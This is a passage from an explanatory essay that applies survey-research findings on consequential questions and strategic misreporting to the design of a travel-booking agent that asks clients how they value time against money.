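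The theory has also held up outside the laboratory. Before a Rhode Island village voted on a public water supply, 48% of survey respondents supported it at $250 per household per quarter. In the binding vote, 46% of voters did. These were decisions about public projects, so they are only indirect evidence for how to write a travel agent's message. But they are a reason for the agent to send the question when ready to book, and to say so in the message.

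### Answering for the outcome

Even people who know the consequences may not answer the question as written. The 2000 draft points out that people respond to the result they expect, which may differ from the one described. Suppose a client values an hour at $70 but expects the fast train to arrive an hour late. They would expect to pay $100 to save one hour instead of two, so they would choose the slow train.

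That answer is right for this trip if the client is correct about the delay. If the agent knows that the train is usually punctual, it should say so before asking. Either way, the answer is misleading evidence of how the client weighs time against money. If the software stores it as "an hour is worth less than $50", it may later book the slow train on a reliable line where the client could save two hours for $120. That would leave them $20 worse off.

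Survey researchers run into the same problem when people distrust a government's promises. In *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, Sun models people who believe that a survey will affect policy but doubt that the policy will deliver its benefits. They state a lower value than they would if they were sure of getting the benefits, and researchers often discard their answers as protests. The travel agent could offer an optional reason, such as "I don't trust the arrival time", and not store answers that come with one.

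Storing the answer can also give people a reason to misreport. Suppose the client who values an hour at $70 expects the train to be on time. Choosing it makes them $40 better off, and if the answer affects only this trip, they gain nothing by misreporting their preference. But suppose the railway can see stored answers, and refusing today would persuade it to cut the fast fare by $20 on each of the next ten trips. The client would give up $40 now to save $200 later. Carson and Groves expect people to behave this way with existing products, and to exaggerate their interest in new ones.

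However, lower stated values don't prove that people are bargaining. Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat asked 927 French residents to choose between redesigned tourist offers. Those who believed more strongly that their answers would affect policy were more engaged and opted out less often, but were willing to pay less. They may have been trying to keep prices down or thinking harder about the cost.

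The problem gets worse when an answer counts toward a group decision. Someone in the heart transplant survey who thought others cared too little about disadvantaged communities could have exaggerated to pull the average toward their view. Carson and Groves also warn that with three or more options, or a series of questions, the best answer may depend on what the person expects others to choose or on what they have already said. The "neither" button adds another option, but the train client isn't competing with other voters. They might press it to make the agent look for a better deal, which does no harm if the agent works for them and infers nothing from the reply.

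It is better to limit what the answer can affect than to hide the consequences. Hiding them wouldn't solve these problems, because people would still guess what their answers were for, and their guesses would differ. If the answer decides only today's booking, a client who answers to get the outcome they want is telling the agent what it needs to know. If the agent wants to use the answer again, it should keep the answer from anyone who sets prices and check the stored rule against the client's next real choice before relying on it.
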